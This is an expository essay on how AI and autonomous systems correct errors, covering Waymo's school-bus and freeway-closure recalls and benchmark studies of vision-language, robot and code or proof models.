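A car that illegally drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone gets no physical error signal, so somebody who knows the traffic law has to notice the violation. People outside Waymo did much of this noticing. NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta. A Waymo car had stopped on a side street facing the right side of a school bus, then driven around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing the extended stop arm and coming close to students who were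 getting off. Waymo's chronology also includes an incident on the same date, 22 September, but the descriptions differ and may concern different cars. NHTSA inferred from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded the violations. The school district had documented 19 by 24 November. That day, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had a fix, whether it would file a recall, and whether it would stop driving when children travel to and from school, as the district had requested.

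### What a recall changes

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 cars, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last of those cars had received the hotfix, so the recall did not change the cars. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that the recall removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road.

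A software recall adds a public description of the defect and the remedy, which NHTSA can later compare with what the cars do. NHTSA doesn't approve the remedy in advance. In June 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars had entered freeway construction zones. The first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) described the remedy only in general terms, and Waymo had not yet finished installing it. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA asked the company to check that the published details matched its records. Waymo supplied a fuller description in an amended version on 2 July, after updating every car.

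Waymo's forms don't describe how it tested either update, and rare faults are hard to test for. If a car wrongly drives on in one of every 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, a test of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of missing the fault. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 encounters. Engineers can replay recorded encounters in a simulator much faster than cars meet new ones, but the simulator contains only situations that somebody has recorded or imagined. Running the new software across the whole fleet, among real buses, is a harder test. If failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate.

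### A correct stop and a wrong answer from a person

Waymo's remote staff also correct its cars during trips by advising them. On 12 January 2026, two months after the hotfix, their advice led a car to commit a violation after it had initially made the right decision.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, describes an unoccupied Waymo car heading east on a street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash.

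Five human drivers passed the same bus. Three did so after the Waymo car had stopped, a fourth before the agent answered, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past it. This supports Waymo's argument that people often break this law too. It also means the robotaxi behaved better than the drivers around it until a person intervened.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the human agent told the car in January that the bus had no active signals. The video may have been unclear, or the agent may have misread a clear picture. In either case, the November hotfix could not have prevented the violation. The hotfix keeps the software from putting the rule about priority vehicles ahead of the duty to wait, but the car moved because of the agent's answer.

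A second agent checking the first one's answer will often make the same mistake if both rely on the same blurred video, as two sensors do in heavy spray. A safer design would make the car wait whenever its own cameras show something like an extended stop arm, regardless of the agent's answer. Waiting would add little delay, because the car has already stopped and the bus will soon leave. Similarly, after the collision in San Francisco, it would have been safer for Cruise's car to stay put than to move.

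The NTSB opened its investigation, HWY26FH007, on 23 January. By then the Austin district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). The investigation also covers the district's other incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

### Whether the school bus fix worked

Waymo expressed confidence in the fix when it announced the recall on 5 December 2025, saying that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

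Austin's counts give some support to Waymo's view. The district had documented 19 incidents by 24 November, 20 by early January and 23 by late January. Allowing for holidays, the last four came in about five and a half school weeks. The first 19 came in at most 14 weeks, if the count began with the school year in mid-August. At that earlier pace, the district would have documented seven or eight more by late January, not four. With numbers this small, a drop that large would have about a 13% chance of occurring even if nothing had improved. The drop also falls far short of Waymo's goal, which was for the cars to remain stopped every time.

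On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency may then demand another recall or take no further action.

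The same article gives Austin's total as 19 and adds six violations that Atlanta public schools recorded. But NHTSA had cited 19 in its email a year earlier, so that total can't show how the cars behaved after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping its own total confidential.

Whether it is bad news for Waymo that "most" of the incidents came after the fix depends on how far its cars drove before and after it. At two million miles a week, they drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025. If NHTSA counted incidents until the day it opened the query, the period after the fix was about 35 weeks, excluding school holidays. The fleet was growing, so at an assumed average of 3 million miles a week, the cars would have driven about 105 million miles in that period. If the fix had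 made no difference, about 85% of the incidents would have come after it, so a bare majority would mean that the rate per mile had fallen by more than 80%.

If NHTSA's count ended in late January 2026, the cars would have driven only about 13 million miles in school weeks after the fix, so a majority of the incidents falling in that period would mean that the rate had gone up. The public figures are consistent with either case.

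Bot Mutiny quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March. There may still have been incidents, because a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. The first known case didn't, and NHTSA lists only eight citations from the Austin district. But Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks in autumn 2025. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks since March. If police and school districts have been issuing citations as readily as before, the lack of citations is good evidence that the cars now behave much better.

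NHTSA and Waymo could both be right. The violations may have continued through the winter for reasons the hotfix didn't address, such as wrong answers from remote staff, and then stopped after later changes. In that case the fleet did correct the error, but the remedy described in Waymo's recall was not enough.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures followed a similar pattern, except that those after the remedy came closer together. The table combines Waymo's June recall with Rivers's account of one from November.

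| Dates in 2026 | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Did the same in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

One car made this mistake on 11 April and five more made it on 19 April, so anything Waymo learned from the first case did not prevent the others. The Field Safety Committee began to review the Phoenix cases on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

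A month later, seven cars already on the freeway in the Bay Area failed in a different way, by driving between the cones that separated their lane from the closed one. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, a car may have detected the cones and driven between them anyway. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June the Safety Board decided on a recall.

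The June recall covered 3,871 cars. The remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The last change is useful when recognition fails, because it doesn't require the software to be certain. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet four days later.

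The next entries Waymo listed began on 1 October. The remedy may have worked for three months, or Waymo's review may have gone back only that far. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. The word "exposure" suggests that this update was meant to keep cars away from closures, much like the interim remedy for flooded roads. Such a measure can't help a car that meets a closure anyway.

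Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, a day before the update. This may be a separate event from the one on 9 November, or one of the dates may be wrong. If all three cars entered before the update, the evidence against the update is weaker.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November over two recent incidents (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The first was the entry into the construction closure on Route 101, and the second was a Waymo car's attempt to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV concluded that Waymo's earlier corrective actions had not ended the hazard. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the construction closure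 and no car had hit anything. It then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, its second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, which appear to cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The recall for closed freeway lanes (26E086) has no final remedy yet, and the cars stay off freeways in the meantime.

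### Directions from the police

The other November recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and the car apparently didn't stay stopped. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

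This failure shows a limit of Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. If an officer tells a driver to wait and a bus then passes between them, the driver must keep waiting even though the officer is out of sight. Driving software has to store the officer's instruction, just as Uber's software in Tempe needed to store the pedestrian's earlier positions.

The car on Interstate 280 had a different problem with the police, involving what Californians call a traffic break, in which a patrol car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the patrol car because the officer swerving across the road clearly didn't want drivers to pass. He argues that driving is partly a social activity and that robotaxi companies will have to work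 through its unwritten rules case by case.

If Hogan is right, fleets will correct errors slowly in this area, however well each update works. A fix for ramp-closure signs did not help with cones, and a fix for traffic breaks may not help with an officer at a junction.

### What the incident counts can show

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times between 11 April and 18 May and 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, two periods of about five and a half weeks each. Without mileage, these counts can't show whether the rate fell after the June remedy. If the cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn as in the spring, the rate per mile fell by more than half, but if they drove half as many, it rose by about 70%.

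The entries also aren't independent. Five cars entered on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Because the cars run the same software, a layout of signs or cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. The 13 entries in the spring may therefore reflect only three or four confusing closures. Faster correction would help most with these repeated entries. If Waymo had kept other cars off each stretch of road as soon as the first car entered it, it could have prevented most of the entries without new software.

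None of the 24 freeway entries ended in a collision or injury. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports this for the spring entries, and Waymo said the same of the autumn ones. Even if the entries were independent, this record would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per entry, because at that risk there would still be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 24 entries. Construction workers could reasonably object to a much lower risk.

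The cars' ability to avoid people is a better reason to think that the risk of a collision was low. In the school bus recall, Waymo wrote that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while a car drove past a bus. The same is probably true in a construction zone, so a car that wrongly enters a closed lane could still brake for a worker there. Corrections like this, made within a second, may have limited the harm from errors that the fleet had not yet corrected. Nobody has published a test of how well they work among workers, cones and parked machinery.

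When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A fleet can have an excellent overall record and still handle one rare situation badly, so this comparison doesn't answer the complaint about buses. It is even less relevant to the freeway ban, because Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeway driving. Judging the bus complaint would require comparing how often Waymo cars and human drivers pass illegally, as a share of their encounters with school buses. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't give them.

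Falling crash rates would be the best evidence that fleet correction works in general, but the available figures don't establish a trend. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes was almost the same in the IIHS study, which ended in 2024, as in Waymo's own figures through June 2026. However, the methods differed, and Waymo's figures combine all years. A steady advantage could mean that software updates changed little, or that they offset harder driving as Waymo expanded into new cities. To tell which, researchers would need to compare successive software versions on the same streets, which is hard while companies can keep the versions in their crash reports confidential.

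Faults show up sooner in a larger fleet, but they also recur more often before the fix arrives. In the school bus case, the first known failure came soon after the August release had reached most of the fleet, so finding it faster would have saved little time. Most of the eight weeks went into diagnosis, the decision, testing and installation. Waymo reportedly plans to increase its fleet about fivefold, to 20,000 cars. At that size, the same fault and eight-week repair would have led to about 60 citations instead of 12. To keep the number at 12, Waymo would have had to finish the repair in about 11 days.

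## Whether cameras and robot bodies make language models more reliable

Robotaxis differ from human drivers in many ways at once, as does one software release from the next. Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because developers often make a vision-language model by attaching a component that converts images into a form the model can process to a finished text-only model, then training the combination further. Researchers can then give both versions the same test.

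### The same questions, with and without training on images

In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 30 models on more than 1,700 test items about the senses, 1,400 of them multiple-choice questions with four options. The researchers wanted questions that people can answer by imagining a situation but seldom write about, so that a model couldn't recall the answer. One question is whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back, and another is whether frying or steaming a fish is louder.

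Four of the vision-language models had a text-only counterpart in this test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after vision was added.

| Text-only model → vision version | All questions | Sight | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 38.3 → 41.6 | 32.6 → 35.3 | 52.4 → 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 43.0 → 45.6 | 31.4 → 35.9 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
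| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.4 → 51.0 | 39.9 → 41.7 | 73.1 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B → Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.3 → 63.9 | 52.8 → 54.5 | 86.3 → 87.5 |

Vision raised scores by 2.3 percentage points on average, and by 2.7 points on the questions about sight. Scores rose in all four pairs, so the gain may be real, but images may not explain all of it. For example, the later training of the Qwen2 vision models also included text conversations. Model size mattered much more, since the larger text-only Qwen2 model scored 13 points higher than the smaller one.

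The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for seven graduate students. But on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, it scored 92% and the students 88%, although it has never smelled or tasted anything. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the knowledge claim, that a system can't learn such things without contact with the world. On sight, the only sense the vision models had been trained in, the students scored 85% and no model scored above 61%. The model that did best on sight, Qwen-Max, was text-only.

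The hardest sight questions required spatial reasoning. For instance, if you cut the digit 3 in half horizontally, the lower part opens to the left, but Claude answered that it opens upward. So the sight questions may have been harder because they took more steps to work out.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues used 349 groups of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big", and measured whether a model's internal representation of the first word was closer to that of its synonym than to that of its opposite. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, did best overall at 72%, while its vision version scored 64%. But CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, scored highest on words about sight, at 75%. Some ways of training on images may teach more about appearance than others.

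The study's main limit is that the models received no images during the test. It measured the lasting effects of training on images, but a camera should help most when a model can look at what it is being asked about. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and most of their visual training used still pictures that people had chosen for them, which is very different from the active learning that Pezzulo and colleagues consider important.

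### Driving questions with the picture removed

DriveBench, a test presented at the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference, does include images. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues asked 12 vision-language models questions about road scenes under 17 conditions: clear images, 15 kinds of corruption such as fog or a failed camera, and no visual information. The table shows how often seven of the models correctly identified what another road user was doing.

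| Model | Clear image | No image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

People who had the clear images scored 93.3%.

A model can do this well without a picture because the question contains clues. A typical question asks whether the object at pixel position (480, 520) in the front camera is going ahead, turning left or turning right. That position is near the middle of the image, where the object is usually a vehicle in the lane ahead, and most vehicles go straight. In the data Xie and colleagues used to build the test, "going ahead" was the right answer to 79% of the questions about the car's own next movement.

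The answers were rebalanced to make guessing less effective, but LLaVA-1.5 still got half the questions right, with or without the image, by consistently answering "going ahead". Even with a clear view of the road, the best models scored only 10 points higher than LLaVA-1.5.

GPT-4o scored the same with and without the picture, so the camera did not make the model more reliable on this task. The model could still have used the picture to correct some guesses, if misreading the picture spoiled as many others.

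The lowest scores in the table may reflect better behaviour. With three options, random guessing would get about 33% right, so Phi-3's 17.5% suggests that it often declined to choose. The scoring counts this as wrong, even though it is the only honest answer when there is no picture.

Results on images corrupted with bad weather were similarly misleading. People's accuracy fell sharply on these images, while most models' accuracy hardly changed. The models' small drop was often a sign that the picture had contributed little to their answers, rather than a sign of robustness as it was in the object detectors tested with simulated fog and snow.

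The models had some information about the condition of their images. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the problem in the question, for example by referring to a snowy day, many models became less willing to commit to an answer, and LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. When the researchers asked which kind of corruption an image had, GPT-4o chose correctly 40% of the time and the best model 52%. Without such a prompt, the models usually answered as if nothing were wrong. A car that relied on one of these models would have the same problem as the Teslas whose software did not warn the driver about fog.

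Xie and colleagues also had a vision-language model identify how an image was corrupted and select a program to clean it up before a camera-only detector processed it. Across six kinds of corruption, the detector's mean average precision rose from 20.1 to 25.1, compared with 41.6 on clear images.

One objection to DriveBench is that it identifies objects by pixel coordinates. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA* that such coordinates are rare in the material these models learn from, so a low score may mean only that the model failed to interpret the question. They drew labels on the objects instead. When asked which label was inside a white box, the models they tested were right 70% of the time on average and the best was right 87% of the time, which would not be possible without using the image. For DriveBench, Xie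 and colleagues also ran a version with a box drawn around the object, to check that their findings didn't depend on the coordinates.

Wang and colleagues then trained models further on labelled driving scenes. The models answered more questions correctly and drove better in a simulator, although driving had not been part of that training. What they learned from simulated images also carried over to real ones. So training can correct at least part of a model's poor use of its camera.

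Newer models have some of the same weaknesses. *Embodied4C* (Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated cars, drones and robot arms. It found that reasoning about space and time was the main obstacle to reliable performance, and that a model's size mattered less than how well its training had connected images with language.

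### Invented answers

GPT-4o had no image when it said that a car was going ahead, so its answer was a guess even if it was correct. An accuracy score counts correct guesses as successes. A guess like this is dangerous for a driver or engineer who relies on the explanation, because it reads like an observation.

DriveBench also had another language model, GPT-3.5, score the answers and explanations from 0 to 100 using detailed instructions, but this didn't solve the problem. On questions about the car's behaviour, GPT-4o averaged 45 with clear images and 50 with none. On questions that asked for predictions, removing the images lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score from 49 to 6 and Phi-3.5's from 45 to 5, but GPT-4o's only from 51 to 49.

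A camera could increase or reduce the number of invented answers. It supplies facts that a text-only model would have to guess, but it also lets people ask about a particular scene, and the model can get those answers wrong. DriveBench can't show which effect is larger, because all 12 models were built to take images. It does show that models with image input can still give answers that don't describe the image. A fair test would give a text-only model and its vision version the same questions, allow both to say they can't tell, and count unsupported answers separately from wrong ones.

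### Robots that reach for missing objects

In tests on robots, a wrong answer has physical consequences. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and produces movements for a robot. Many of these models are vision-language models trained further on recordings of people operating robots.

Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. By 2025 many models completed more than 90% of these tasks, but the test scenes were almost identical to the training scenes. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one feature at a time in *LIBERO-Plus*. The table gives success rates from October 2025 for three of the ten models they studied. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are open models, and π0 comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

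| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera position or angle | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Arm's starting position | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Objects added or moved | 31.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

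These robots certainly depended on their cameras. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero.

They also tested what a second camera adds. The standard OpenVLA-OFT has one camera that views the whole scene and another on the robot's wrist, and a variant has only the first. In the unchanged scenes, the standard version succeeded 97.1% of the time and the variant 95.3%. When the researchers moved the main camera, the standard version succeeded in 59.7% of trials and the variant in 16.8%. The wrist camera also helped with changes in lighting and with image noise. When the arm started from a different position, however, the variant did slightly better (43.7% against 37.2%). This is some of the most direct evidence that an extra sensor makes a robot more reliable, though most of the benefit appeared only when the main camera's view was disrupted.

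A model can use a camera and still not check what is in front of it. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup it had learned to pick up in that scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. It had apparently learned which movement went with which scene.

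Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a more striking example of the same behavior in *LIBERO-PRO*. They removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene and told the robot to pick it up. The arm moved to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of soup there, it grasped the soup. Replacing the instruction with nonsense such as "xxx" produced nearly the same movements.

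Moving the target object far enough reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero. A newer model, π0.5, tolerated about twice the distance, and on one group of tasks it still succeeded 38% of the time after the objects had moved. LIBERO-Plus reports a smaller drop for changes in object layout, partly because it averages the effects of moving the target and adding unfamiliar objects, and the added objects did much less harm.

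The robot had an error signal that a text-only model lacks, because its cameras showed an empty space before, during and after it tried to grasp the missing bottle. But its software had not learned to stop in response.

### What newer robot models have fixed

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. In October 2025, OpenVLA-OFT had the highest total score among the existing models in the study, 69.6%. In November 2026, *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.6% for a model from Microsoft and several universities, which cuts the failure rate from about 30% to 5%. The same model succeeded in 99.4% of the original LIBERO tasks but only 63.2% of those in LIBERO-PRO, even though the researchers left out the changes to the environment. On RoboDojo, another simulated test, it scored 26.5%, and the best model in the comparison scored 32.3%.

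A model can also score well overall and still have a serious weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026), from October, reports 87.8% overall on LIBERO-Plus but 60.9% when the camera moves. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model that ranked fourth of fourteen in June completed only 9.8% of the tasks with a moved camera. Scores also depend on how difficult the changes are. *Leap-VLA* (2026), from November, reports 80.4% for the easiest level of changes and 53.3% for the hardest.

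Much of the improvement seems to come from more varied training. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate with a different starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

Some of that variety doesn't require a robot. Liang and colleagues used 24 million still images in addition to about 9,800 hours of robot demonstrations. Their software draws a virtual robot arm into a picture, works out where the objects are in three dimensions and calculates how the arm should move to reach one. The pictures improved the finished model's performance on later tasks, even though no robot had made these movements. The researchers note that such pictures can't replace recordings of real contact, which contain information about forces and motion. Still, some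 of this robot's added reliability comes from images that other people took, much as a language model learns from what other people wrote.

More computation can also help. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a vision-language model that reasons in words before it moves the robot. In November 2026, it completed 21.9% of LIBERO tasks when set to reason briefly and 74.4% when set to reason at length. The simulated sensors were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model processed their data.

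Faults inside the control loop remain a problem. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance to the images, the instruction, the robot's position readings, its commands and the scene. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most damage, cutting success to a third of its normal rate on average. Errors in the measured position of the gripper cut it to 39% of normal.

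The models kept 48% of their normal success rate when commands were delayed and 70% when commands were dropped. A likely reason is that the next observation after a dropped command shows the arm's actual position, so the model can make up the missing movement. With a delay, the feedback itself is faulty because the arm keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

The models also differed in how much they relied on one sense. In the most severe test of missing data about the robot's own position, three of the seven lost at least 93% of their normal success. The other four did about as well as in the mildest version of that test. The fused driving detectors that failed completely without lidar depended on one sensor in the same way as the three models that failed here.

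### Robots that practise

All of these robots received feedback from their sensors while they worked, but most had learned only from human examples. The best evidence for the value of a body comes from robots that also learn from the results of their own actions. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, November 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a two-armed robot to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

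The robot learns from demonstrations, then attempts the task. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control when the robot makes a serious mistake. These corrections are a form of DAgger, but Amin and colleagues found that they were not enough on their own. Taking over disrupts the task, experts do it with varying skill, and they can't easily teach subtle things such as working faster.

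A second neural network therefore learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty. The value V of a situation is the expected total from then on, so if success is likely, it is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. The training method then judges a series of N movements by its advantage:

A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

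Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so those movements went better than predicted. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the network now predicts 120 more steps, the advantage is −10 − 120 + 100 = −30. The method marks movements as good if their advantage exceeds a threshold and bad otherwise, but it always marks the expert's corrections as good. The robot trains on both good and bad movements, together with their marks. When it later does the job, the software prompts for good movements.

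On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, this training cut the failure rate by about half or more. It also more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour. A double espresso counted as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds without spilling the coffee or dropping the part that holds the grounds. In separate demonstrations, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The company tested its own system. It also trained a specialist model for each task, so the results don't show that practice at making coffee reduces mistakes in other work.

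The robot's own attempts were clearly useful, but people decided which of them had succeeded. A camera can record a shirt folded with its collar facing down, but without the label, the training software has no way to determine that the collar should have faced up. The second network reduces how much people have to teach. In DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for each situation, whereas here one label for a whole attempt helps the network find where the attempt started to go wrong.

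## Error correction from code execution and proof checking

When Physical Intelligence trained its robot to make espresso, a person had to label each attempt a success or a failure. For a computer program or a mathematical proof, software can often supply that label without a camera or a body. If such checks catch many errors, a system that works only in language has something to correct it. To measure what these checks add, researchers first need to know how well a model corrects itself without them.

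### Revising an answer with no new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again. Accuracy usually fell. After two rounds, GPT-4's score on school mathematics dropped from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions dropped from 75.8% to 41.8%.

When the researchers used the answer key to stop GPT-3.5 from revising correct answers, its common-sense score rose to 89.7% instead. Most of that rise could have come from guessing. The questions have five options, so a model that picked at random among the options it hadn't tried would fix half of its wrong answers in two rounds and score about 88%.

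Newer models do better, especially when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that required setting each variable to true or false so that a long formula came out true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Reviewing their answers removed about two thirds of the models' errors on average and rarely made a right answer wrong. On expert-level exam questions, which offer no such check, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one percentage point.

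Whether revision helps also depends on how good the model was to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses this identity:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Suppose revision corrects 35% of a model's wrong answers and makes 5% of its right answers wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 points, but a model that starts at 95% loses 3 because it has far more right answers than wrong ones. Zhang tested 29 open models in 82 combinations of model and task, and always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of those combinations.

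Models that reason at length before they answer can recover from mistakes along the way, as the experiments with inserted errors showed. They seem to do this mostly before reaching a first answer. In *FoE* (2026), 67% of reflections before the first solution were real corrections, but after it, reflections that corrected nothing outnumbered real corrections. *First Try Matters* (2025) likewise found that once a model had proposed an answer, its later reasoning mostly repeated or justified it.

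### What a test or a proof checker adds

Suppose a model writes a function that averages a list of numbers. Software runs the function on inputs whose correct outputs somebody has specified. The function correctly returns 3 for the list 2, 4, but it stops on an empty list because it tries to divide by zero. The software adds an error message with the line number to the model's input, and the model writes a new version. This repeats until every test passes or the budget runs out.

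A proof assistant does something similar for mathematics. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The proof assistant Lean reads proofs written as code. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message, its location and the "goal state", which lists what has been proved at that point and what remains to be proved (*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, 2026).

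Several studies have measured how much models gain from feedback from code execution and proof checking. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a small Llama model solved 46.7% of a set of programming problems by itself and 57.3% after it received the results of running its code. The score of a small model specialised in programming rose from 81.5% to 85.1%. The average gain in *PROBE* (2026) was 5 percentage points. In *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026), the share of held-out theorems proved rose from 19.1% to 31.5% when a model could use Lean's errors to repair failed steps.

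Precise feedback works better than vague feedback. *Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion Control* (2026) had a model write programs that control how fast a computer sends data over a network. After two rounds of feedback every program compiled, but some still failed the performance checks, which gave the model less information than compiler errors did about where the fault was.

These gains could come from the content of the error message or from having another try. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) tested a model on 50 programs that didn't compile. The model repaired 94% of them when it received the compiler's messages and 92% when it learned only that the program had failed. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) separated the two explanations more carefully, using theorems that the models had found difficult. The table shows how many of them each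 model proved within four attempts.

| What the model received with the theorem | Qwen3.6-27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The error message from its failed proof | 41 | 30 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the error message | 40 | 12 |
| Its failed proof and a similar error message from another problem | 27 | 12 |

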